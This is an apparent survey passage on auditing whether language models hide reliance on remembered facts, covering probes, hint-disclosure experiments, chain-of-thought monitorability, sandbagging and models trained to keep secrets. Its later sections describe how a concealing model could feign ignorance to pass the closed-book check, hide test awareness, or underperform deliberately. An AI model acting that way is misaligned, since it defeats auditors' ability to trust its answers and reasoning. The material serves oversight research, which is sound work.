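Asadi and colleagues suspected that models might ignore images even when they have them, as well as inventing images when they don't. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the activations. They ran each question with and without its image, then sorted the full runs into three groups:

- A run was mirage-like if both answers were the same and the two responses used similar words.
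- It was not mirage-like if the model, without the image, said that it was unsure or couldn't answer.
- It was ambiguous if the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different answer or used different words. The researchers left these runs out.

The researchers also built matched pairs to make it harder for a probe to rely on wording. GPT-4o-mini rephrased each question four times. If some versions led to a mirage-like run and others didn't, they kept one of each. The two runs in a pair therefore had the same image and almost the same question.

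There were two main kinds of probe. The ordinary probe was trained on activations from the run with the image, and the difference probe was trained on the difference between the activations of the two runs.

These are the accuracies after training on matched pairs and testing on equal numbers of each class, so guessing would score 50%. The probes read the residual stream, and the text-only classifier reads the model's response:

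| Model and benchmark | Text only | Ordinary probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology (VQA-RAD) | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, medical exams (MedXpertQA) | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, radiology | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, academic subjects | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, medical exams | 45% | 57% | 76% |

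The difference probe scored as high as 97.4%, but it doesn't save the auditor any work, because it needs a second run for every answer. An auditor who has both runs can compare the two answers directly, which is how the researchers made the labels.

Some of the probe's accuracy probably also comes from how the labels are defined. A run counts as not mirage-like when the model says, without the image, that it can't answer. The probe's input is the difference between activations from the runs with and without the image, so if the image-free activations reflect the refusal, the input already contains much of the label.

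Only the ordinary probe would work in a product that runs the model once, and its accuracy of 57–75% is too low for checking individual answers. If 10% of answers were mirage-like and the probe were right 72% of the time for both classes, then out of 1,000 answers it would correctly flag 72 and wrongly flag 252, so fewer than a quarter of the flags would be right. Probes on single attention heads reached 81%, but the researchers picked the best of many heads by test accuracy, so that figure is too high.

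The matched pairs reduced the influence of wording. When the researchers trained on all the labelled runs instead, the text-only classifier scored 68–82% and beat the ordinary linear probe for both models on all three benchmarks. With matched pairs, the probe beat the classifier by 1–13 points. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much, since the number of matched examples ranged from 18 to 314.

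### Invented images and clues in the text

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. With a spurious image, the model represents visual content that isn't there and answers from it. With a textual bias, it answers from the wording of the question without using the image. Cleaning up the questions would reduce textual biases but probably not spurious images.

Their main evidence is that the ordinary probe worked best on radiology questions. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the radiology questions with mirage-like answers as unanswerable without the image, compared with 58% for academic subjects and 50% for medical exams. If most radiology mirages are spurious images and the other benchmarks mix both kinds, a single probe should detect the radiology mirages more easily.

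They also measured how much the question's text helps the model:

text advantage = ln p(correct answer | question) − ln p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, this averaged −0.41 on radiology, 0.30 on medical exams and 1.20 on academic subjects. The radiology questions therefore gave the model no useful hints on average, which fits the theory. But another test went against it. If mixing two kinds of mirage makes them harder to detect, separating the questions that need an image from those that don't should raise the probe's accuracy. When the researchers did this on the two harder benchmarks, accuracy stayed at 58–61%. They reply that a model may not need an image for the same questions as a person. If so, nobody has yet separated the two kinds well enough to test the theory, which the researchers themselves call a hypothesis.

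### Labels copy the mistakes of the test behind them

A model that gives the same answer after its context is removed may still have used the context when it was available, and relied on memory only when it wasn't. If the training labels come from comparing the two answers, a probe learns to classify these cases as ones where the model ignored its context.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, the two-run test wrongly flagged 40 and missed 20. A probe that learned the test's labels perfectly would score 100% against those labels but would be right about only 40 of the answers.

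A probe that correctly identified every use of memory would agree with the labels only 40% of the time, and a researcher would probably discard it. More training data or a better classifier can't fix this, because the problem is in the labels. Leaving out ambiguous cases, as Ben-Levi and colleagues did, makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than real use. When they counted the ambiguous runs as mirage-like instead, their probes' accuracy fell substantially.

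Some researchers label examples by what the model could have memorized. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared activations with and without a Wikipedia passage in nine models with 7–32 billion parameters. They treated passages from before March 2017 as part of the training data and passages from after February 2018 as new. Their classifier ranked a random older passage above a random newer one 71–95% of the time. They say the classifier can't identify the source of a single answer, because a model can use a passage in its context even if that passage was also in its training data.

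The labels are also doubtful. All nine models came out in 2024, so they had probably trained on many of the supposedly new articles too. The classifier may have learned to tell older articles from newer ones. On a different benchmark it did no better than chance, which the researchers attribute to how that benchmark selects its passages. But we would also expect chance performance if the classifier relied on the age of the articles.

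A probe can also accurately detect something other than whether an answer relied on unstated knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, a 2025 paper on the ProbeRAG system, trains a probe to detect whether a statement in a document conflicts with the model's knowledge. For the filing, this might show that the model has some knowledge of the company, but it wouldn't show whether that knowledge affected the answer.

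### When the wording is enough

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura tested whether probes for hallucinated answers use the retrieved documents. They fed finished answers to a model with the question and the documents, with only the question, and with neither. A probe that checks an answer against the documents should do much worse when the model is given only the answer.

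On long financial documents, their probe had an average precision of 0.97 with everything included. Average precision summarizes how many of the flagged answers are right as the probe flags more of them, and random flagging gives a baseline equal to the share of positive examples. The researchers calculated how much of the improvement over this baseline remained without the question and documents:

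answer-only share = (answer-only score − baseline) ÷ (full score − baseline)

The result was 80.6%. If half of the examples were positive, the answer alone would have scored about 0.88. The documents contributed to the probe's success, but most of it came from how the answers were written. On another set, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the incorrect answers, the answer alone did nearly as well as all the inputs together. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions and answers written by people, the answer alone was much less useful.

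The same problem affects other benchmarks. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) scored 0.98 (chance is 0.5) on a popular hallucination benchmark by comparing the wording of its correct and false answers, without using any activations. Their probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. The question can also contain clues, and *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that this inflates the reported scores of many detectors.

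These studies are about hallucinations, but wording is an even worse guide to hidden reliance, because an answer from memory can use exactly the same words as an answer from the filing. This rules out some probes. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) have a second model read the documents, question and answer, and apply a probe to the second model's activations. This is useful for finding unsupported statements from commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't access. But the probe must give the same score to two identically worded answers to the same question about the same filing, even if one came from the filing and the other from memory.

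### Controls for each shortcut

The auditor can check for these problems before relying on a probe:

| What the probe may detect | Control | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A passage is present | Add unrelated passages to questions that the model answers from memory | The scores move towards "context" |
| The answer's words are in the passage | Put those words in an unrelated passage | The scores move towards "context" |
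| The model knows the fact | Include known facts where a counterfactual edit changes the answer | The probe still indicates "memory" |
| The topic, company or date | Match these in both groups, and test on companies left out of training | Accuracy drops sharply |
| The wording | Train a classifier on the text alone, and run the probe on the answer without the document | Either one does almost as well as the full probe |
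| Chance patterns in the training data | Shuffle the labels and train again | Accuracy on new examples stays above chance |
| Errors in the behavioural test | Test the probe on labels from a different method | It agrees only with the labels it trained on |

The third control is only a partial check. An edited filing conflicts with the model's memory, so a probe that passes this control may still fail when the filing and the memory agree.

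Topic can greatly affect these scores. For Mistral-7B, Yu and colleagues also tried using only the size of the change in activations when they added a passage. This scored 0.93 on their original passages but only 0.58 when they controlled for topic by comparing passages on similar subjects. A classifier that used the direction of the change did about as well on the original passages but much better with the control.

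No single control is enough to establish what a probe detects. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe has found a real pattern but doesn't identify that pattern. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports probes that easily beat the shuffled-label control but did not always beat a classifier that read only the text. The paper rightly doesn't claim that its controls removed every effect of wording or context.

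### Labels that come from changing the model

One way to avoid circular labels is to intervene in the model instead of comparing its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different question, copying activations from a run with written reasoning into a run where the model answers directly. Each label records whether this produced the right answer, which happened for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe learns to predict the label from the activations alone. All activations from one question go into the same set, training or test, because activations from a single chain of reasoning are very similar.

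During the full run, an auditor could disable some of the attention heads that recall facts, then label the run by how much the probability of "no" falls. Because the filing is present in this run, the auditor would not mistake memory the model falls back on only when the filing is missing for memory it uses when the filing is there. But if the filing supports "no" strongly enough on its own, the probability may barely change even when memory contributed. Disabling the heads may also damage the model's ability to read the filing.

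Training two versions of a model gives better labels for cases where the sources agree. Trinh and colleagues trained models on cybersecurity texts and kept the questions that a model could answer without documents only after this training. An auditor could extend the idea to invented companies:

1. Write filings for many invented companies, some healthy and some in trouble.
2. Train a copy of the model on made-up news reports, which describe a bankruptcy for some companies and ordinary events for others.
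3. Give the original model and the copy the same filing and the same question.
4. Label the copy's run "memory contributed" if it gives "no" a clearly higher probability than the original does, and "no contribution" if the two probabilities are about equal.
5. Train a probe on the copy's full runs, and test it on companies that were not in the probe's training data.

The reports about ordinary events make every company familiar to the copy, so the probe can't succeed by recognising a familiar name. This design also covers the case that AttriWiki leaves out of its training examples, where the filing and the memory both support "no". Nobody has yet reported a probe trained this way. It might not work on real companies, because a model may store a few made-up reports differently from a bankruptcy it encountered in thousands of articles.

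## Influences and steps missing from the written reasoning

Suppose the auditor has good evidence that the memory of the bankruptcy helped produce the "no". The reliance is hidden only if the model didn't disclose it, so someone still has to read the answer and the chain of thought. Different ways of checking the same text for disclosure give very different results.

### The hint experiment

Most research on disclosure uses hints. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. This is context ablation applied to a single cue, because the run without the hint shows what the model would otherwise have answered. The result is usually one number:

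disclosure rate = runs that switched to the hinted answer and mention the hint ÷ all runs that switched to the hinted answer

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues put such cues into prompts in 2023 and found that models rarely mentioned them, even when the cues changed their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models and reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cues only 39% of the time.

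On a question with four options, a model that changes its answer for a reason unrelated to the hint will pick the hinted option about a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces such coincidental matches by using open-ended questions. It also uses only wrong hints, on questions the model otherwise answers correctly, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake.

Hint experiments may not predict how often models state the remembered facts they rely on. A hint is a sentence in the prompt that the model can quote, while a remembered fact may affect how the model interprets the filing without appearing as text.

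### What counts as a disclosure

The simplest way to check whether written reasoning acknowledges a hint is a keyword search. For hints about the model's own earlier answer, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searches for "previously", "prior answer" or "consistent". This search would count "this is consistent with the data" as an acknowledgment, and it can miss acknowledgments that are paraphrased. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) uses an even looser search, which accepts phrases such as "note that" and "I see that" that are common in reasoning unrelated to hints.

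Other researchers ask a second model to judge. Young compared three methods on 10,276 runs in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open models. Keywords alone found a disclosure in 74.4% of the runs. A combined method, in which a panel of three models judged the runs that the keywords had missed, found one in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every run itself, found one in 69.7%. For some kinds of hint the gap was much larger:

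| Hint | Keywords, then a panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information about the grading | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Leaked or unauthorized information | 88.4% | 79.4% |

In a typical disputed case, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The keywords match, but Sonnet classifies the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor's suggestion as an aside. Of the 2,034 runs with an expert's opinion, there were 883 in which only the combined method found a disclosure and 2 in which only Sonnet did.

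Young considers both readings defensible, because one method looks for a mention of the hint and the other for dependence on it. But according to *Lie to Me*, which reports on the same runs, the panel and Sonnet had the same instructions to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The combined method is more lenient largely because the panel never saw the runs that the keywords had already accepted. Young had no human judgments to compare the methods with, so we don't know which was closest to the truth.

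The auditor should therefore record whether the model names the influence separately from whether it admits that the influence mattered. A model might write, "This company later went bankrupt, but I will judge only the filing." The auditor learns that the model knows about the bankruptcy, but that knowledge may still have affected its judgment.

Model graders also need to be checked against human labels. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a grader that agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Overall agreement can be high despite such errors if disclosures are rare.

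Another approach avoids the argument over wording. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would have answered without the hint. This also catches a model that credits a hint that made no difference. The study combines the share of influenced runs that the reader detects with the share of uninfluenced runs that it clears:

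score = √(share of influenced runs detected × share of uninfluenced runs cleared)

Training on this test raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points out of 100. The improvement didn't extend to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one, so the model may have learned to report only a particular kind of influence.

A reader of the model's reasoning about the filing could predict what the model would say if the same filing came from an unknown company. A reader who sees only an argument about the debt ratio will predict "no". If the model answers "yes" to a well-disguised filing, its reasoning has misled the reader, however it was worded.

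### Motivated reasoning

A model engages in motivated reasoning when it builds a case for an answer that something else has already decided. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for this in Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They took multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense, and for each question they hinted at every option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a made-up earlier answer from the model itself, or a tag in the prompt that marked the correct choice. They then sorted the runs into three categories:

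| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | a different option | the hinted option |
| Resistant | a different option | the same as without the hint |
| Aligned | the hinted option | the hinted option |

The made-up earlier answer changed the models' answers most often, and the tag changed them least often. Models changed their answers least on algebra and more on common-sense questions, where it is easier to argue for a wrong option. Gemma, the smallest model, had the largest share of motivated runs.

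A resistant run is easy to recognize because its answer doesn't match the hint. Motivated and aligned runs both end in the hinted answer, with reasoning that supports it. To tell them apart, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on the residual stream from just before the model began to reason and from the end of its reasoning. For hints from an expert or a tag, they left out every run whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't filter the runs with a made-up earlier answer, so the reasoning in some of those may have mentioned that answer.

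The probes were compared with GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the whole prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint. It then judged whether the tested model would have answered differently without the hint. The probe at the end of the reasoning did clearly better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better for Llama. The early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, even though the tested model hadn't written anything yet. When the early probe also had to separate motivated runs from resistant ones, it ranked a random motivated run above a random other run 65–82% of the time.

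This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the hint's influence, but weaker evidence that they contain more than the text does. The probes learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled questions with the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A larger text monitor, or one trained on the same labels, might have narrowed the gap.

The labels are also imperfect because, as with the filing, an unchanged answer in an aligned run doesn't prove that the hint contributed nothing. A probe could also succeed by detecting disagreement between the hint and the model's own judgment, since that disagreement separates motivated runs from aligned ones. The filing and the model's memory of the bankruptcy agree, so such a probe would have nothing to detect.

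Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, including those where the researchers had left out reasoning that mentioned the hint. They were less accurate for Llama but still well above chance. In one example, with an expert's opinion as the hint, accuracy for Qwen at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle towards the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end.

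Because of the drop in the middle, an auditor who reads activations at only one point in the reasoning could miss an influence that is visible at another. The drop doesn't mean that the model had lost access to the hint, which was still in the prompt and available to its attention heads.

### Attributes that change decisions

In a hint experiment, the researchers already know what to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that nobody had thought of. They tested seven models on decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions:

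1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender or the formality of the writing.
2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of an application that should differ only in that attribute.
3. The tested model decides on both versions.
4. A statistical test compares how often the decision changes in each direction. Random changes should roughly cancel out, while a real influence pushes more decisions one way.
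5. A grader reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of the responses cite the attribute as a reason, the researchers drop it, because the model is disclosing it often enough.

They measured each effect as a difference in approval rates:

effect = approval rate with the attribute − approval rate without it

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, a net difference of about 90 decisions in 2,500. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The model could treat the auditor's debt ratio the same way, presenting a true fact as fatal or tolerable depending on what it already believes.

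Five of the seven models favored women in the loan task, and three favored applicants with better English. In every task, the unstated effects of gender and race favored women and minority groups. The researchers warn that the edited applications may have differed in other ways, which could affect the direction of these effects. A reasoning-trained model, QwQ-32B, had as many unstated biases in the loan task as its ordinary counterpart, so the extra training didn't seem to make its written reasoning more transparent.

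The search seems fairly reliable for the attributes it tests. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 secret biases in a model's instructions, the search found 34, and it correctly flagged none of the 40 that the model had been told to state openly. Their grader agreed with people on 84% of 100 examples, and when it erred, it usually marked a disclosure where people saw none. But the search can't find an influence that the first model doesn't propose. It also finds only tendencies across many applications, so a net shift of 90 decisions doesn't identify which applicants got a different answer because of their religion.

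An auditor could use this method on the filing by varying the company's name, its industry or the tone of its management report. But the method only tests the influence of things in the input. Changing the name might show that the model's answer depends on which company it is, but it would not show what the model learned about that company in training.

### Whether reasoning keeps a model closer to its documents

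Tao and colleagues found that the two reasoning models they tested, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, relied less on their documents than most other models did, even though step-by-step reasoning gives a model more room to quote them. Their method, CoPE, measures the share of statements in an answer that follow from the context. On English questions, this share levelled off at about 70–75% for most models but reached only about 55% for the two reasoning models.

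The results for ordinary models told to reason step by step are harder to interpret. According to the abstract, such prompts made models use the context less. In the comparison of prompts, step-by-step prompts raised the share of supported statements but made the answers cover much less of the context. Both can be true because the answers were often less than half as long, and a short answer may be supported by the document and still leave most of it out.

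So written reasoning doesn't reliably make a model rely on its documents. This doesn't show that reasoning models depend more on memory, because CoPE measures the content of the text, not what influenced it. CoPE would count an inference that goes beyond the filing as coming from outside the context, even if the model started from the filing. However, statements from outside the context became more common towards the end of the answers, where a model usually gives its verdict.

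### Missing premises and missing steps

A chain of thought can leave out a premise the answer relies on, such as the bankruptcy, or a computation, such as working out the debt ratio from the balance sheet. A model may calculate the ratio silently and still rely only on the filing. It may also write out every calculation even though it chose its conclusion from memory.

Models can do a surprising amount of computation without writing it down. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked 13 models to answer arithmetic problems immediately, with no written steps. They then put filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about the solution. These are some of the results, each with ten worked examples in the prompt:

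| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves through its interface, so that figure may not be comparable. Without filler or any written steps, GPT-5.5 multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time.

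In another test, Opus 4.5 had to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It had to work out whether the product was odd before writing any of it, and its output would not show that calculation. It followed the rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was as accurate as before. Filler made no significant difference on two harder rules. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from following the odd-number rule in 0% of cases to 98.8%, but its multiplication got much worse.

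It isn't clear that the filler works by giving the model room for extra computation. In one setting, filler still helped Qwen when the researchers stopped the filler tokens from attending to the question, so the computation at those tokens couldn't have been about that question. The tasks are artificial, and filler helped much less than ordinary written reasoning. But the study shows that a step's absence from the text is only weak evidence that the model didn't perform it.

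Context ablation helps more with missing premises than with missing steps:

| What the reasoning leaves out | Example | What removing the filing shows |
|---|---|---|
| A premise from memory | The company later went bankrupt | If the answer stays "no", the debt ratio wasn't needed, but the premise remains unknown |
| A premise from the filing | A lawsuit that the model never mentions | If the answer changes, something in the filing mattered, and removing one passage at a time may locate it |
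| Steps of a calculation | Comparing interest costs with income | Whether the model needed the figures, but not what it did with them |

In the first row, several explanations remain possible. The answer may rest on the model's knowledge of the bankruptcy, an accounting scandal or the decline of the whole industry, or it may be a guess based on the wording of the auditor's question. Each explanation needs its own test, such as a recall question about the bankruptcy or the same question about a healthy competitor. The model's own account can suggest what to test, but like the original explanation, it may omit what influenced the answer.

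### Monitoring without readable reasoning

Some experimental models reason in a few vectors that never become words, instead of writing out their intermediate steps. This is called latent reasoning, and it takes less compute. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) asked how much an overseer loses when latent reasoning replaces a readable chain of thought. They used versions of Llama-3.2-1B that reasoned in text, in vectors, or not at all, and further trained each one to rely on hints that gave the correct answer.

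The monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the answer, using only the run with the hint. The figures below are the chance that it ranks a random influenced run above a random other run, on datasets that weren't used to train the monitors:

| How the model reasons | Monitor | Math | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| In text | Prompted model reads the text | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| In text | Trained model reads the text | 0.89 | 0.64 |
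| In text | Probe on the answer's activations | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| In vectors (CODI) | Trained model reads the text | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| In vectors (CODI) | Probe on the answer's activations | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | Probe on the answer's activations | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Not at all | Probe on the answer's activations | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The kind of task mattered more than whether the reasoning was readable. In math, the written steps often led to one number while the model gave another, taken from the hint. The researchers found this mismatch in 79% of influenced runs and 4% of the others. In question answering, where they counted a mismatch if the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option, the figures were 26% and 7%. A model can find plausible support for almost any answer to an open question. When the researchers forced a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions,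 the trained text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

These results come from one very small model that the researchers had trained to follow hints, so the numbers won't carry over directly. The explanation probably will, and it makes the auditor's job harder. Whether a company will repay its loans is an open question, and a high debt ratio is consistent with the answer "no". An auditor reading the reasoning would therefore find no mismatch, even if the answer came from memory.

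### Whether incomplete reasoning is still informative

Many researchers defend reading the chain of thought even though it leaves things out, because an incomplete text can still be enough to catch a problem. They distinguish faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect how the model reached its answer, from monitorability, which requires only that a reader can detect the behavior of interest.

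Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025, as Baherwani and colleagues summarize it, that models may leave out their real reasons on easy questions but often have to write out their reasoning on hard problems. Some of the evidence above supports this. In Young's data, all three methods found a disclosure in most of the influenced runs. On math, Ferreira and colleagues' text monitors did almost as well as a probe. Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to hide its work on one question inside its written reasoning about another, but the model found other ways to get the reward.

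Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint experiments exaggerate the problem. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the influenced runs didn't mention the hint, although a grader that misses most disclosures would inflate that figure. They argue that an explanation has to compress a very complicated process, so an omission may make it incomplete rather than false.

One of their tests measures how likely a model is to mention the hint at least once in several attempts. For Gemma-3-4B, this was close to 90% with 16 attempts when the hint was a professor's opinion. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and more attempts made little difference with less obvious hints. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its runs would reach 90% by chance over 16 attempts, but the result is still useful to an auditor who can run the model that many times.

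Their strongest evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(with the hint, original reasoning) − p(without the hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(without the hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(without the hint, original reasoning)

With a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even when the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The reasoning text therefore helped cause the answer. But this doesn't help the auditor much. A model could write a one-sided paragraph about the debt ratio because it remembers the bankruptcy, and that paragraph could push it towards "no" in the same way. The paragraph would then be part of the cause of the answer without revealing the memory behind it.

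In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested the written reasoning more directly by inserting flawed reasoning into a model's own chain of thought. To pass, the model had to respond to the inserted reasoning and explain any change of position. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs failed, mostly because the reasoning and the answer supported different positions without explanation. Failures were more common in math and code than in law or reviews of papers. As in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, contradictions may be easier to see when a problem has only one right answer, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that models are more honest about law.

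The argument that hard problems force models to write out their reasoning is also much stronger for computation than for premises. A long credit analysis may need written steps, but remembering that a company went bankrupt needs none, however difficult the rest of the question is. The chain of thought is therefore more likely to expose a bad calculation than a remembered outcome. Running the model on the filing many times and reading every response is still worthwhile, because a single mention of the bankruptcy would show that the model knows about it, though not that its other answers relied on it.

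## Models that conceal what they know

The closed-book run works only if a model without the filing answers from memory when it can. A model that merely omits its sources will usually do that. A model trained or told to hide the bankruptcy may instead reply that it can't tell without the filing, then let the bankruptcy influence its answer once it has a filing to cite.

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this undetected when testers pushed it to. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in rare cases, earlier versions of that model seemed to obscure that they had taken reckless measures to finish a task. Most of the evidence, though, comes from model organisms, models that researchers build with a known flaw to test whether an audit can detect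 it.

### What the two runs would show

Suppose the auditor tests an ignorant model, which never learned of the bankruptcy, an open model, which knows and says so, and a concealing model, which knows and feigns ignorance. We would expect these results:

| | Ignorant model | Open model | Concealing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | "No", citing the debt ratio | "No", citing the debt ratio and the bankruptcy | "No", citing the debt ratio |
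| Closed-book run | "I can't tell without the filing" | "No, it went bankrupt" | "I can't tell without the filing" |
| What the test suggests | reliance on the filing | open use of memory | reliance on the filing |
| Is that right? | yes | yes | no, if memory contributed |

A model that doesn't know about the bankruptcy and one that consistently hides it produce the same outputs, so an auditor can't use abstention to tell them apart, even over many runs. The test would therefore clear the model that hides the bankruptcy, though it would flag one that only omitted it, because that model would still answer "no" without the filing.

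When researchers remove a document from the prompt, ordinary models respond differently depending on whether they remember it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), replacing a relevant paper in the prompt made models hedge 47 points less often if they didn't remember the paper, but only 14 points less often if they did. A model built to hide its memory of the paper should behave as if it had none, with a drop closer to 47 points.

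A model may also abstain without concealing anything. Instructions can suppress recall, as Canedo found, and training can teach models to decline when something is missing, as Ahmed and colleagues did with images. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking partly on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for responding that it couldn't do the task. On questions about charts with the images removed, 9% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier o3.

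Marking a deletion can also change how a model behaves. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models notice missing text much more reliably when a placeholder marks the gap. Without a placeholder, they may treat a missing article as they did the missing images, and *Beyond Facts* (2025) describes models that made up the missing article. Marking the deletion could therefore make all three models, including the open one, abstain more often.

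The gap might also be a cue that the conversation is a test, and a model trained to hide things from auditors could respond to that cue, which would be hard to rule out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to recognize tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. None of the study's three internal methods reliably predicted when the model had recognized a test without saying so.

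Asking the model outright whether it hides things is not much better. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, although three other ordinary models never did.

### Forcing an answer

The auditor could require an answer instead of accepting "I can't tell". Psychologists use this approach on people who may be faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance level, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

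Suppose the auditor asks about 100 companies, half of which failed. A model that guesses at random will get 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time, so a score that low would be strong evidence of concealment. A score near 50 would not distinguish concealment from ignorance, because a model that conceals what it knows can also guess at random.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three models with 3.8–8 billion parameters to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions in four subjects. No model scored below chance (10%) in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. Llama followed it by choosing the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time, regardless of where the right answer was.

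When told to pick the least likely answer, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi 3.0%. These models can therefore avoid right answers, but telling them to "underperform" didn't make them do it. Cacioli suggests looking for changes in which positions a model chooses, which would have exposed Llama immediately. Larger models may underperform in subtler ways.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

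- Taboo models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never say it.
- Secret Side Constraint models, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follow an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to answer in Polish, without revealing what it says.
- User Gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answer as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but deny knowing the user's gender.

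The User Gender models most resemble the auditor's case, because the secret is in the weights and affects answers to other questions. The Side Constraint secret is in the prompt, so ordinary context ablation should expose its influence. If the auditor deletes the encoded text, the answer will no longer be in Polish.

The researchers measured each elicitation method by giving its output to a smaller model, which tried to guess the secret. Two of the methods need only text. In a prefill attack, someone writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model continues the user's side of the conversation.

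The internal methods read the activations from a middle layer. The logit lens shows which words that layer would predict, token similarity finds the words whose vectors are closest to the activations, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features that people can describe.

These are the scores after a direct demand for the secret:

| Information given to the guesser | Taboo | Side Constraint | User Gender |
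|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Reply and logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Reply and token similarity | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Reply and autoencoder descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Reply and prefill attack | 4 | 96 | 95 |
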